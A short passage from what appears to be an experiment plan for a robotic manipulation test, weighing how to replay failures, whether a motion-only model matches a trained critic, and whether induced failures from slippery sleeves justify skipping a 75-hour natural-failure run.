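The replays may take longer than the main test. Replaying ten failures with six stopping times each, and repeating each combination five times, takes 300 runs, or 7.5 hours at the same pace. Training the motion-only model also requires failures that don't appear in the test, although recordings from the critic's training may be enough.

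Slippery sleeves and awkward starting positions produce failures faster but change which failures the test measures, so it makes sense to use them in a short first round. If the motion-only model matches the critic in that round, the team may decide not to wait 75 hours for natural failures. If the critic does much better, the longer test is worth running with new rollouts and the same frozen threshold.
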